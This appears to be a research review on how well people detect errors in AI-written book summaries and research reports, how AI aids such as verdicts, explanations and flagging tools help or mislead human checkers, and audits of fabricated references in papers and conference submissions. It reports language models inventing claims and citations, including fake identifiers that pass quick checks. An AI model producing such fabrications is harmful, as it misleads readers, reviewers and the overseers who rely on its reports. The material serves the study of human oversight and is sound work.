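Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 freelancers who had already read recent books for pleasure, because paying people to read novels just to check summaries would be expensive. The researchers chose 26 of these books, almost all fiction. Five language models each summarised every book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims.

Annotators labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations from the book. They could search the text, but were instructed to expect to judge most claims without rereading it. They earned $200 per book and spent about 11 hours on the work, or a little over five minutes per claim. That excludes the time they had spent reading the book, perhaps six hours at 250 words a minute.

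The models, all now outdated, differed widely. Annotators rated 69% of the claims in Mixtral's summaries as faithful, compared with 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Only five of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful according to the paper's main text, or four according to an appendix, and none of those four was by Claude 3 Opus. Summaries by Claude 3 Opus averaged about 23 claims, so if errors were independent, only about 11% of its summaries would be free of them.

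About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. In one summary, the character Patricia Liu confronts a woman who has sold her daughter's manuscript. The book contains no such confrontation, but no single sentence proves its absence, so only someone who knows the whole story can be sure. Annotators had a similar problem with claims about themes and style, and some remarked that the only adequate citation would be the entire book.

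Many faults were in the summary as a whole rather than in any single claim. Annotators complained of important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5. They also found events in the wrong order in a third or more of each model's summaries.

Kim and colleagues did not measure how many errors the annotators missed, but one of their checks allows a rough estimate. A second reader labelled 115 of the same claims, from two books, and the two readers agreed on 91% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. If the only labels were faithful and not faithful, and both readers flagged claims equally often, then each flagged about 15 claims, including about ten that both flagged. Pólya's formma for misprints would put the total at about 23 errors, so each reader would have found roughly two thirds of them. This assumes that every flag was correct and that the readers missed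 errors independently.

The researchers also looked for claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries that an annotator judged. They found 46 pairs, and annotators had given both claims in every pair the same label. This is only weak evidence that annotators did not become careless over 11 hours, because someone who misremembers a scene will misjudge it both times, and annotators may also have remembered their earlier answers.

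Checking is much faster without the book. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) hired four proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, mark every confusing passage and write a question about it. The proofreaders never saw the books. They spent about half an hour on each summary, compared with a little over two hours in the study by Kim and colleagues, even though the summaries in that study were probably shorter. They marked 1,193 passages in 200 summaries. The work took 100 hours and cost $3,000.

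Proofreaders can catch some contradictions this way. In one summary, a character marries his brother to a woman named Cynthia, and a proofreader asked how this was possible if Cynthia was the brothers' mother. But most of the passages they marked had gaps, such as not saying who a mysterious man was. Inconsistencies appeared in only about 1% of sentences. A proofreader has no reason to question a false claim that fits the rest of the summary, like the one about Patricia Liu.

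The proofreaders later reviewed passages that others had marked and agreed that about 80% were confusing, which is a measure of precision. Chang and colleagues did not measure recall because they had no complete list of errors, but they cite earlier studies in which annotators had low recall when marking errors in machine-written text.

### Hundreds of claims in one report

A research report can contain many more claims than a book summary. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through two randomly chosen AI-written reports sentence by sentence and found 728 claims, an average of 364 per report. Some needed no outside evidence because they were common knowledge or repeated something the report had already established.

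If a report has 200 claims that need checking, checking them at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. The table shows how long 200 claims would take at the pace of three studies. The last row covers more than 400 hours of work on 944 claims, including repeated reviews of the same claims.

| Study | What people checked | Time per claim | Time for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Biographies, against Wikipedia | 15–35 seconds | 50 minutes to 2 hours |
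| Kim and colleagues | Summaries of books they had read | 5.4 minutes | 18 hours |
| Huang and colleagues | Selected claims in research reports | At least 25 minutes | At least 85 hours |

Huang and colleagues paid an average of $30 an hour, so 85 hours of checking would cost about $2,500 for a single report. Their claims were harder to check than most because they selected the important and doubtful ones. In their pilot study, one difficult claim could take hours to check.

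One of their examples shows why. A report said the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The specialist who checked this found that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025. The cited press release discussed other studies and did not include the figure, though a different trial had reported a similar preference. A quick search might have found that result and made the claim look right.

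Even finding the relevant source can be slow. Han and colleagues report that only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. The rest relied on a source cited elsewhere in the report. In their example, one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a new type of solar cell, and the next explains the improvement without a citation. A reader who checks only the sentences with citations would skip more than a third of the checkable claims, and checking the rest requires working out which source supports each one.

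Two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience independently compared 100 randomly chosen claims with their sources. Their kappa was 0.80, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found that the sources supported 82 claims and did not support five. The other 13 presumably received a separate label for sources that the checkers could not open.

Five unsupported claims out of 87 is about 6%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%. At 6%, a report with 200 such claims would contain 11 or 12 unsupported ones, and a person who catches 80% of errors would have less than a 10% chance of finding them all. The study does not show how many errors people miss. Han and colleagues created false claims by changing numbers and reversing meanings, but they used them to test automatic checkers.

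Sampling is one way to save time. LONGEVAL tested it for ranking summaries, and Huang and colleagues used it because nobody could check whole reports. But a random sample of 40 claims from a report containing 364 would include only about one in nine of its errors. Choosing the most important or suspicious claims should do better, if the method for choosing them is good.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

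The specialists whom Huang and colleagues tested with hidden claims were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper on the topic. Each specialist wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered with reports, and then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test used 15 reports, so there seem to have been only about five specialists.

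The specialists received about 40 claims per report. The researchers favored claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had doubted. In one of the hidden false claims, the researchers swapped the names of two papers, so that each received credit for the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300. Neither claim looks wrong unless the reader opens the sources or knows the literature well.

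The specialists had reported high confidence in their answers, but they scored 60.8% on the hidden claims. That score depends on how their three possible labels (supported, inconclusive and contradictory) were counted. When Huang and colleagues scored AI checkers, they merged the last two into "unsupported". They do not say whether they did the same for the specialists, but they probably did, because they had designed the hidden claims to be either supported or unsupported.

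If so, the specialists did worse than someone who rejected every claim. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were unsupported, so rejecting all 143 would have scored 83.9%.

The same numbers put the specialists' miss rate between 28% and 47%, or 33 to 56 of the 120 unsupported claims. The specialists labelled 87 claims correctly and 56 incorrectly. Only 23 of the hidden claims were supported, so at most 23 of the mistakes were false alarms, and at least 33 were unsupported claims that the specialists accepted. The miss rate could be lower if the researchers also counted it as a mistake when a specialist chose "inconclusive" for a contradictory claim.

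These errors were in sentences the researchers had already picked out for checking. A specialist reading the full report would first have to notice that a sentence was worth checking, and would probably miss more errors.

### What AI verdicts added

In each of three more rounds, the specialists returned to the claims where an AI checker disagreed with the current label. They could accept the AI's verdict if its evidence was better, and knew that both the AI and their own earlier answers could be wrong. The table shows their results on the hidden claims, with the number correct calculated from the percentages.

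| Round | AI checker | Correct, out of 143 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | None | 87 | 60.8% |
| First audit | General research agent with GPT-4.1 | 115 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | The researchers' own checker with GPT-4.1 | 122 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | The researchers' own checker with GPT-5 | 130 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they review AI verdicts than when they label claims alone. With two labels, though, the experts still scored slightly lower after the first audit than they would have by rejecting every claim, and barely higher after the second.

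The researchers also published a breakdown of how answers changed, which shows how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much from the specialists. Its totals match the first audit.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist was right at first | 64 claims, all still right afterwards | 23 claims, 19 still right afterwards |
| Specialist was wrong at first | 40 claims, 32 right afterwards | 16 claims, none right afterwards |

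All 32 corrections came from cases in which the AI had the right answer, and the specialists never corrected an answer when both they and the AI were wrong. Accepting every AI verdict would have given them 104 correct claims, or 73%, which is 11 fewer than they got. When only the specialist or only the AI was right at first, the specialists ended up with the right answer in 51 of 63 cases, or 81%.

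The AI therefore supplied the corrections, and the specialists decided which ones to accept. The later gains probably came more from better AI checkers. On all the test claims, including the hidden ones, the three checkers alone agreed with the benchmark's labels 69%, 83% and 87% of the time, in the order they were used. This comparison favours the checkers, because the specialists had taken some of those labels from them.

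The judging may not require a specialist. When Huang and colleagues had one AI checker review another's verdicts, the result was always more accurate than the reviewed checker alone. Comparing two independent answers seems to help even when no human does it.

No control group of specialists reconsidered their answers without an AI verdict, so some of the improvement could have come simply from reconsidering. The 16 claims that the specialists and the AI both got wrong suggest that reconsidering alone achieved little, but the AI's wrong answers may have reassured the specialists.

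Of the time the specialists spent on the test claims, 65.5% went to the first pass and 34.5% to the three audits combined. The number of claims that needed work fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits. Per claim, the first audit took a little over half as long as the first pass, and the last took less than a third as long, partly because the specialists already knew the reports and the evidence. An editor who started with the AI's verdict would save the time of the first pass, but would have no answer of their own to compare with the verdict.

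The researchers calculated that accuracy after the last round would have been 85.3% instead of 90.9% if specialists had audited only half of the disagreements, and 76.2% if they had audited only a quarter.

### Does the catch rate fall with length?

None of these four studies compared short and long versions of a text containing the same errors. The most direct observation comes from the pilot study by Huang and colleagues, in which annotators stayed focused for the first several claims but performed worse as sessions and reports grew longer. The researchers give no figures for this decline, and the annotators were members of their own team. The team responded by adding a progress display and saved checkpoints to the annotation software, so that specialists could stop and resume.

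The 1982 experiment by Glenberg and colleagues comes closer to a controlled test of length. Students missed more contradictions when two introductory paragraphs came first. But those texts had only three paragraphs, so we can only infer how length affects the catch rate in a 30-page report from results on shorter texts and from what we know about fatigue and time pressure.

Comparing detection rates across studies doesn't settle whether length makes a difference. In STORYSUMM, freelancers caught 58% of the unfaithful summaries of short stories. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists caught between 53% and 72% of the hidden unsupported claims when the researchers used two labels, even though the reports were far longer. But the specialists were better qualified and knew which sentences to check, and the errors were of different kinds.

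The argument that people catch a smaller share of errors in longer reports is strongest for contradictions within a report. A report with 40 claims has 780 pairs of claims that could conflict, and one with 200 claims has 19,900. Readers don't compare every pair, so to notice a conflict they have to remember one claim when they read the other. Checking each claim against outside sources can miss a conflict, because a checker may find a source for both claims.

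To test the effect of length directly, researchers could plant the same errors in a 10-page report and in a 50-page version with more correct material, then randomly assign people to check one or the other. If both groups had two hours, people with the long version might catch fewer errors because they had to hurry. Giving both groups the same time per page would make a difference in catch rates better evidence of fatigue or forgetting. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since people might flag more passages in a longer text, whether or not those passages contain errors.

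## Tests of tools that help people find errors

Checking every claim in a long report can take days, so developers have built tools that do part of the checking. A tool may show passages from the source, an AI system's verdict, a list of possible errors or a corrected version of the text. Researchers test these tools by having people judge the same kind of material with and without them.

An aid that includes an AI's verdict usually helps people when the verdict is right and misleads them when it is wrong. If the AI flags a correct statement, people may raise a false alarm, as the freelancers in STORYSUMM did when they accepted some of GPT-4's suggestions. If the AI approves a wrong statement, people may miss an error they would otherwise have caught.

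### Source passages and search results

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, had 162 American adults check short answers about three online articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model write these plausible false answers, including one that placed a Scottish study in Canada.

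A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third read an explanation by a language model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
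| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the percentages above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accepting a correct answer raises the second and third rows equally, so the gap between them depends only on how people treated the wrong answers.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the types of error did. People with AI explanations missed about 59% of the wrong answers and almost never rejected a correct one. People with the three paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but also rejected the most correct ones. Because most answers were correct, missed errors had little effect on overall accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong answers, comes to about 82% for both the article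 and the paragraphs, and 69% for the explanations.

When an answer was a single fact, the kind of help people got made no measurable difference to their accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article did better than people given AI explanations. They also seemed to do better than people given three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. Three paragraphs may leave out something a checker needs to judge a summary. The same could happen with a long report, which contains many statements that draw on several parts of a source.

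The experiment was a severe test of explanations because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected to a false answer anyway. A model instructed to look for errors would probably have misled people less.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared giving people search results with having them search for themselves. The 560 American participants each rated the accuracy of nine short AI answers from 1 to 5. As in Nahar's earlier experiment on warnings, a third of the answers were accurate, a third contained a minor fabrication and a third a major one. One group saw only the answers, one also saw the top three Google results, and one had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

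| Average rating | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor fabrications | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major fabrications | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People were more sceptical of fabricated answers when they saw fixed search results or searched for themselves, and those who searched for themselves also rated accurate answers higher. The gap between ratings of accurate answers and minor fabrications was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches. About nine in ten results contained a correct answer in both search groups, so the quality of the results can't explain the difference between them. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer.

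Even people who had searched gave minor fabrications an average rating above the middle of the scale. These ratings don't show how often people missed the fabrications. The search group also had to search, and readers who can choose may not bother.

### AI explanations and verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. Some participants saw only the claims, and others also saw ten related Wikipedia paragraphs. A third group saw the claims with a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

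People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Those who read the explanation took about one minute per claim, and those who read the paragraphs took two and a half. The explanation seems to be the better aid only when the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly are counted together with those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
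|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

The right-hand column includes both true claims that ChatGPT rejected and false claims that it endorsed, so 35% is not the share of errors caught.

The table shows when an explanation is worth more than the source passages. Let p be the share of claims on which the AI is right, g the points that people gain when it is right, and l the points they lose when it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is:

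pg − (1 − p)l

Reading ChatGPT's explanation instead of the paragraphs raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the explanation was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the explanation is right about 70% of the time (19/27). At 78%, the average gain works out to about two points, close to the one point that Si and colleagues measured. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the average gain would be larger, but they would still miss more of its remaining errors than people who read the paragraphs.

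Showing people arguments on both sides protected them from ChatGPT's mistakes but removed most of the benefit when it was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. When asked to support the claim, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third, which misled some participants.

People given both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation took slightly longer than people given only the paragraphs, and were not significantly more accurate. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people given only the paragraphs. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or overstated a harm.

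When people rejected a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labelled a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to recognise.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine versions of an assistant at Google DeepMind to find out which parts of its output mislead people. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Groups of about 70 online workers judged single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Each group saw a different selection of the assistant's output, except for one group that had no help. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was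 right only 60% of the time.

When the assistant was right, unaided workers judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly. Workers who saw only search results and quotations judged 79.3% correctly, and those who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts judged 84% to 86% correctly. When the assistant was wrong, unaided workers judged 61.5% correctly. Workers with search results and quotations did about as well, at 64.0%, but those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided workers. A version of the assistant that showed opposing arguments side by side neither helped nor misled workers.

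Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). If none of the nine versions worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be nearly one in five. But the experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Si and colleagues also suggest that showing people passages is safer than showing them verdicts, so the pattern across the studies is more convincing than this one result.

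### AI-written criticism and proposed edits

An aid can also list possible faults for the checker to confirm. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of up to a paragraph in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The source passages were mostly under 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. One criticism was that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that this was the setting of a video game.

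People who saw the AI's criticisms found about 50% more faults than people who worked alone. They also found 50% more of the intended faults in summaries that others had written to mislead. The second result is more convincing because a simple count of faults can also grow when people accept invalid criticisms.

Most of the faults that the aided group reported came directly from the AI. For every ten faults that unaided people found, aided people reported about 15, of which roughly ten came from the AI and five from their own reading. Aided people may have found fewer on their own because the AI had already listed the obvious faults, or because they didn't look as hard.

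*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that marks unsupported words in a summary, suggests replacements and links each sentence to evidence in the source. In a test on 96 AI-written summaries of news articles, each with planted errors, checkers had three minutes per summary and used the tool for half of them. They caught 79.4% of the wrong words with the tool and 62.2% without it.

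That is a large gain, but it comes from only four checkers, whom the researchers selected as the best of 23 candidates. The qualifying test included one summary with the tool and one without, so it may have favoured people who used the tool well. The researchers don't report false alarms in the experiment. They also tested the suggested edits and the linked evidence together, so either could have produced the gain.

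In a separate test on real errors from eight language models, the tool by itself marked only about 40% of the wrong words. Freelancers who reviewed its suggestions judged that about 95% of the words it marked were wrong. This estimate may be too high, because they saw each suggestion before judging it. When the researchers made the tool more sensitive, it marked about 60% of the wrong words, but only 40% of the words it marked were wrong, so a checker who accepted every suggestion would make more bad edits than good ones.

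### Combining human and AI ratings

The human and the AI can also work separately, with a rule for choosing between their answers. Jain and colleagues had their AI judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of human raters replaced the AI's verdict.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
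|---|---|
| Human majority alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided humans for the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with humans who saw search results and quotations for the doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

The humans decided only the 280 doubtful sentences, on which the unaided majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. By these figures, the AI was also wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, where it was confident. Those mistakes remained, so even perfect human raters would have raised the combined accuracy only to about 93.5%.

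The gain may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used for the test. The raters with quotations worked in a later round, open to people who had already done the task. In a still later round without help, individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining the unaided human majority with the AI gave 90.3%. Practice may therefore explain some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%.

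Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found little benefit in a larger test with newer models. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, including factual questions, reasoning problems and recognising deception by an AI. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the tasks by plurality vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the tasks, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to choose could have reached 78%.

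The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of humans and models. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human group or the AI, whichever was more accurate. The method needs a signal that separates the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Stated confidence had a ROC AUC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance.

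Shi and colleagues also tested two aids. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and left the uncertain ones to the person. The table shows how often people were right on tasks that the model got wrong when working alone.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
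| Gemini's smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Both aids improved people's accuracy on tasks that the models had got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points. The same trade-off appeared with ChatGPT's explanations in 2023, though overall accuracy hardly changed with these two aids.

Neither design gave people much independence in practice. In two of the datasets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The assistants also lacked the web search that the models had used when answering the factual questions alone. The comparisons are observational, so something other than the aids may have contributed to the differences.

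### Warnings and rewards

A warning provides no evidence, so it can work only if people then check the text. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses before the students used it. Students warned that it often summarises academic sources inaccurately were significantly more likely to check its summaries. A similar warning about complex mathematics did not significantly change how often students checked its calculations.

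Some students already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit, set to imitate a real deadline, had kept them from checking. The researchers reported whether students checked, which doesn't show whether they found the errors. In Nahar's earlier experiment, a warning beside each AI answer improved detection only slightly.

Scientific American also reports an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, in which participants received feedback after each task and cash for correct answers. Both measures made them less likely to follow faulty AI answers, but neither stopped this entirely. An editor rarely gets such feedback, because nobody knows which claims in a new report are wrong.

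### Repeated use, long texts and newer models

An aid that helps at first may stop helping as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with more practised raters, search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, led to significantly lower accuracy than working alone.

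People may also lose skill by relying on an aid. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people who judged whether news headlines with images were real. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. The news items differed over time, so harder items may explain some of the decline. Chatbots that asked guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgement later than those that gave direct answers, but sometimes slowed people down at first.

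In most of these experiments, participants judged single claims, short answers or summaries, so they knew where to look. In a long report, a tool that marks suspicious passages also influences which passages people read closely. Suppose a report has ten errors and a tool marks four of them, in line with the 40% of real errors that GenAudit marked. Someone who checks only the marked passages can find at most four. Someone who checks everything without the tool and catches 62%, as GenAudit's testers did in short summaries, would find about six.

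Explanations could save a lot of time, though. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, judging 200 claims would take about 3.4 hours with explanations and 8.4 hours with Wikipedia paragraphs. A checker could read explanations for routine claims and sources for important ones, but would still miss errors in claims that seemed routine.

In DeepFact, the closest test on research reports, specialists reached their own answers first and became much more accurate when they then reviewed AI verdicts. Shi and colleagues propose testing this order as a way to preserve people's independent corrections. But DeepFact can't show whether the order helped, because all its specialists worked that way.

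## Fabricated references in papers, court filings and official reports

In most of the experiments described so far, people knew that some of the text was wrong. Audits look at documents that authors, reviewers or editors have already approved. Most count references to works that don't exist, which are easier to confirm than unsupported claims.

### Telling invented references from mistyped ones

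Authors made mistakes in references long before AI. They shorten titles or give the wrong year, so a reference that matches nothing in a database may still point to a real work.

*GhostCite* checked the citations from eight AI and computer security conferences with a program that looked up each title in academic databases and then on the web. The program flagged a reference if its title differed from the closest match by more than about 10% of the characters. Sixteen assistants then spent a month searching by hand for the 2,530 flagged works. They found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites, code repositories and similar sources, so 71% of the flags were false alarms. Of the remaining 739, they traced 136 to real works cited with the wrong details and could not trace the other 603.

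The same program did far better on references written by 13 language models. When the researchers checked 400 references that it had marked as invalid, only eight (2%) were real. The program did better because the models made up about half of their references. In the published papers, only about one in 3,000 references was confirmed as invalid, so most of the flags came from ordinary glitches. A journal editor who uses such a tool should also expect many harmless flags.

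The researchers also checked 400 references that the program had passed and found no errors. But a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 faulty references went undetected.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit in The Lancet, compared the title in each of 97.1 million references with the title listed in the PubMed database under that reference's identifier. Software and a language model removed mismatches caused by formatting glitches or informal abbreviations, and the researchers searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a reference as an ordinary error if its title turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

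Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing the system's verdicts and estimated its precision at 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated were not fabricated. The reviewers' kappa was 0.71, so they sometimes disagreed about what was fabricated. Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall, and they left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Fabricated references may be more common in that group.

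Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, for their Nature article *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. The company's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and Nature's journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

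Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of invented references without judging each one individually. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without journal publication, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published articles. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT existed. The researchers treated that share as the normal level of typing and matching errors, and counted only the increase above it as invented. This method assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common for some other reason.

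### How many reached print

According to Topaz and colleagues, about one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In *GhostCite*, the share of conference papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Nearly 1% of these conference papers therefore had an invalid reference before the rise. At that rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had one, but about 235 did. AI is a plausible cause of the extra 105 or so. It is a less likely cause of some other invalid references, such as the wrong title that 16 papers give for a paper called AugMix. Authors probably copied that title from the "cite" button on a website that hosts papers.

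Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain invalid references, assuming that the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for all of them. The true number could well be higher, because the tool also marked a few hundred other publications as risky and nobody checked those by hand.

Estimates can differ widely even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years of papers. Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some errors unrelated to AI. The rise in invented references is more certain than their number, because all three audits that cover several years found a sharp increase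 in 2024 or 2025.

### Why reviewers miss them

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 fabricated citations by their most obvious fault. The citations came from 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found the citations by scanning 4,841 papers, so about 1% of those scanned contained them. Its staff checked each citation.

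| Fault | Citations | Example | Quick check that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal | The title suits the topic and the format is correct |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | The real authors of a 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and pages | The names are familiar |
| The identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | A preprint number that opens an unrelated paper | The link works |
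| The template is unfinished | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | None |
| The title is plausible but doesn't exist | 1 | An invented title credited to a researcher who had written similar articles | The title and author fit together |

Many citations had a second fault, which in 29 cases was a link or number that led to a different paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes the same pattern in references written by GPT-4o, an older model. Of 33 invented references that came with a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign to articles, 21 had one that led to an unrelated article. A reviewer who clicked the link without comparing titles would wrongly believe the reference was real.

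Ansari reports that all 100 citations combined several faults, but the coding procedure gave every citation a second fault. Ansari also did all the coding alone, and inferred how the citations got past reviewers without asking any reviewers. For the two unfinished templates, a simpler explanation may be that nobody read those entries.

In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 people who had reviewed papers (76.7%) also said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 (80%) had never suspected a fake one in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who do not check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The researchers recruited through social media and email, so respondents may also have been unusually interested in the topic. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 31 said they came across invented references often or very often. Researchers thus seem to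 know about the problem but not to look for it in other people's papers.

A typical paper in these fields has 30 to 50 references, so checking them at two minutes each would take a reviewer an extra 60 to 100 minutes.

### What share gets caught before publication

Audits of published papers can't show what share of manuscripts with invented references editors miss, because they leave out the manuscripts that editors rejected. Suppose that 10 of a journal's 1,000 published papers contain an invented reference. The editors missed 10% of the affected manuscripts if they rejected 90 others for having invented references, and all of them if they rejected none.

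Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring a miss rate. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected from the preprint server arXiv. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in these manuscripts as in accepted ones, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still got past moderation. Moderators are not responsible for auditing reference lists, and they may have rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well people find invented references when they look for them.

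The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into the journals that later published them, and report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This is a better test of peer review, but it leaves out preprints that no journal published, including any rejected because of their references. Authors may also have removed some of the invented references without prompting from a reviewer.

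The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. If the two sets of papers were otherwise similar, about 90% of the flagged references would disappear before publication. This seems to contradict the 85.3%, but his figure includes unconfirmed flags and manuscripts that journals rejected for any reason. His company also sells the tool.

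Editors who look for invented references find them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to pick out suspicious entries, then checks them by hand. For the 2026 ICLR conference on AI, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed an invented reference but declined to say how many there were, so nobody can work out what share the reviewers would have missed.

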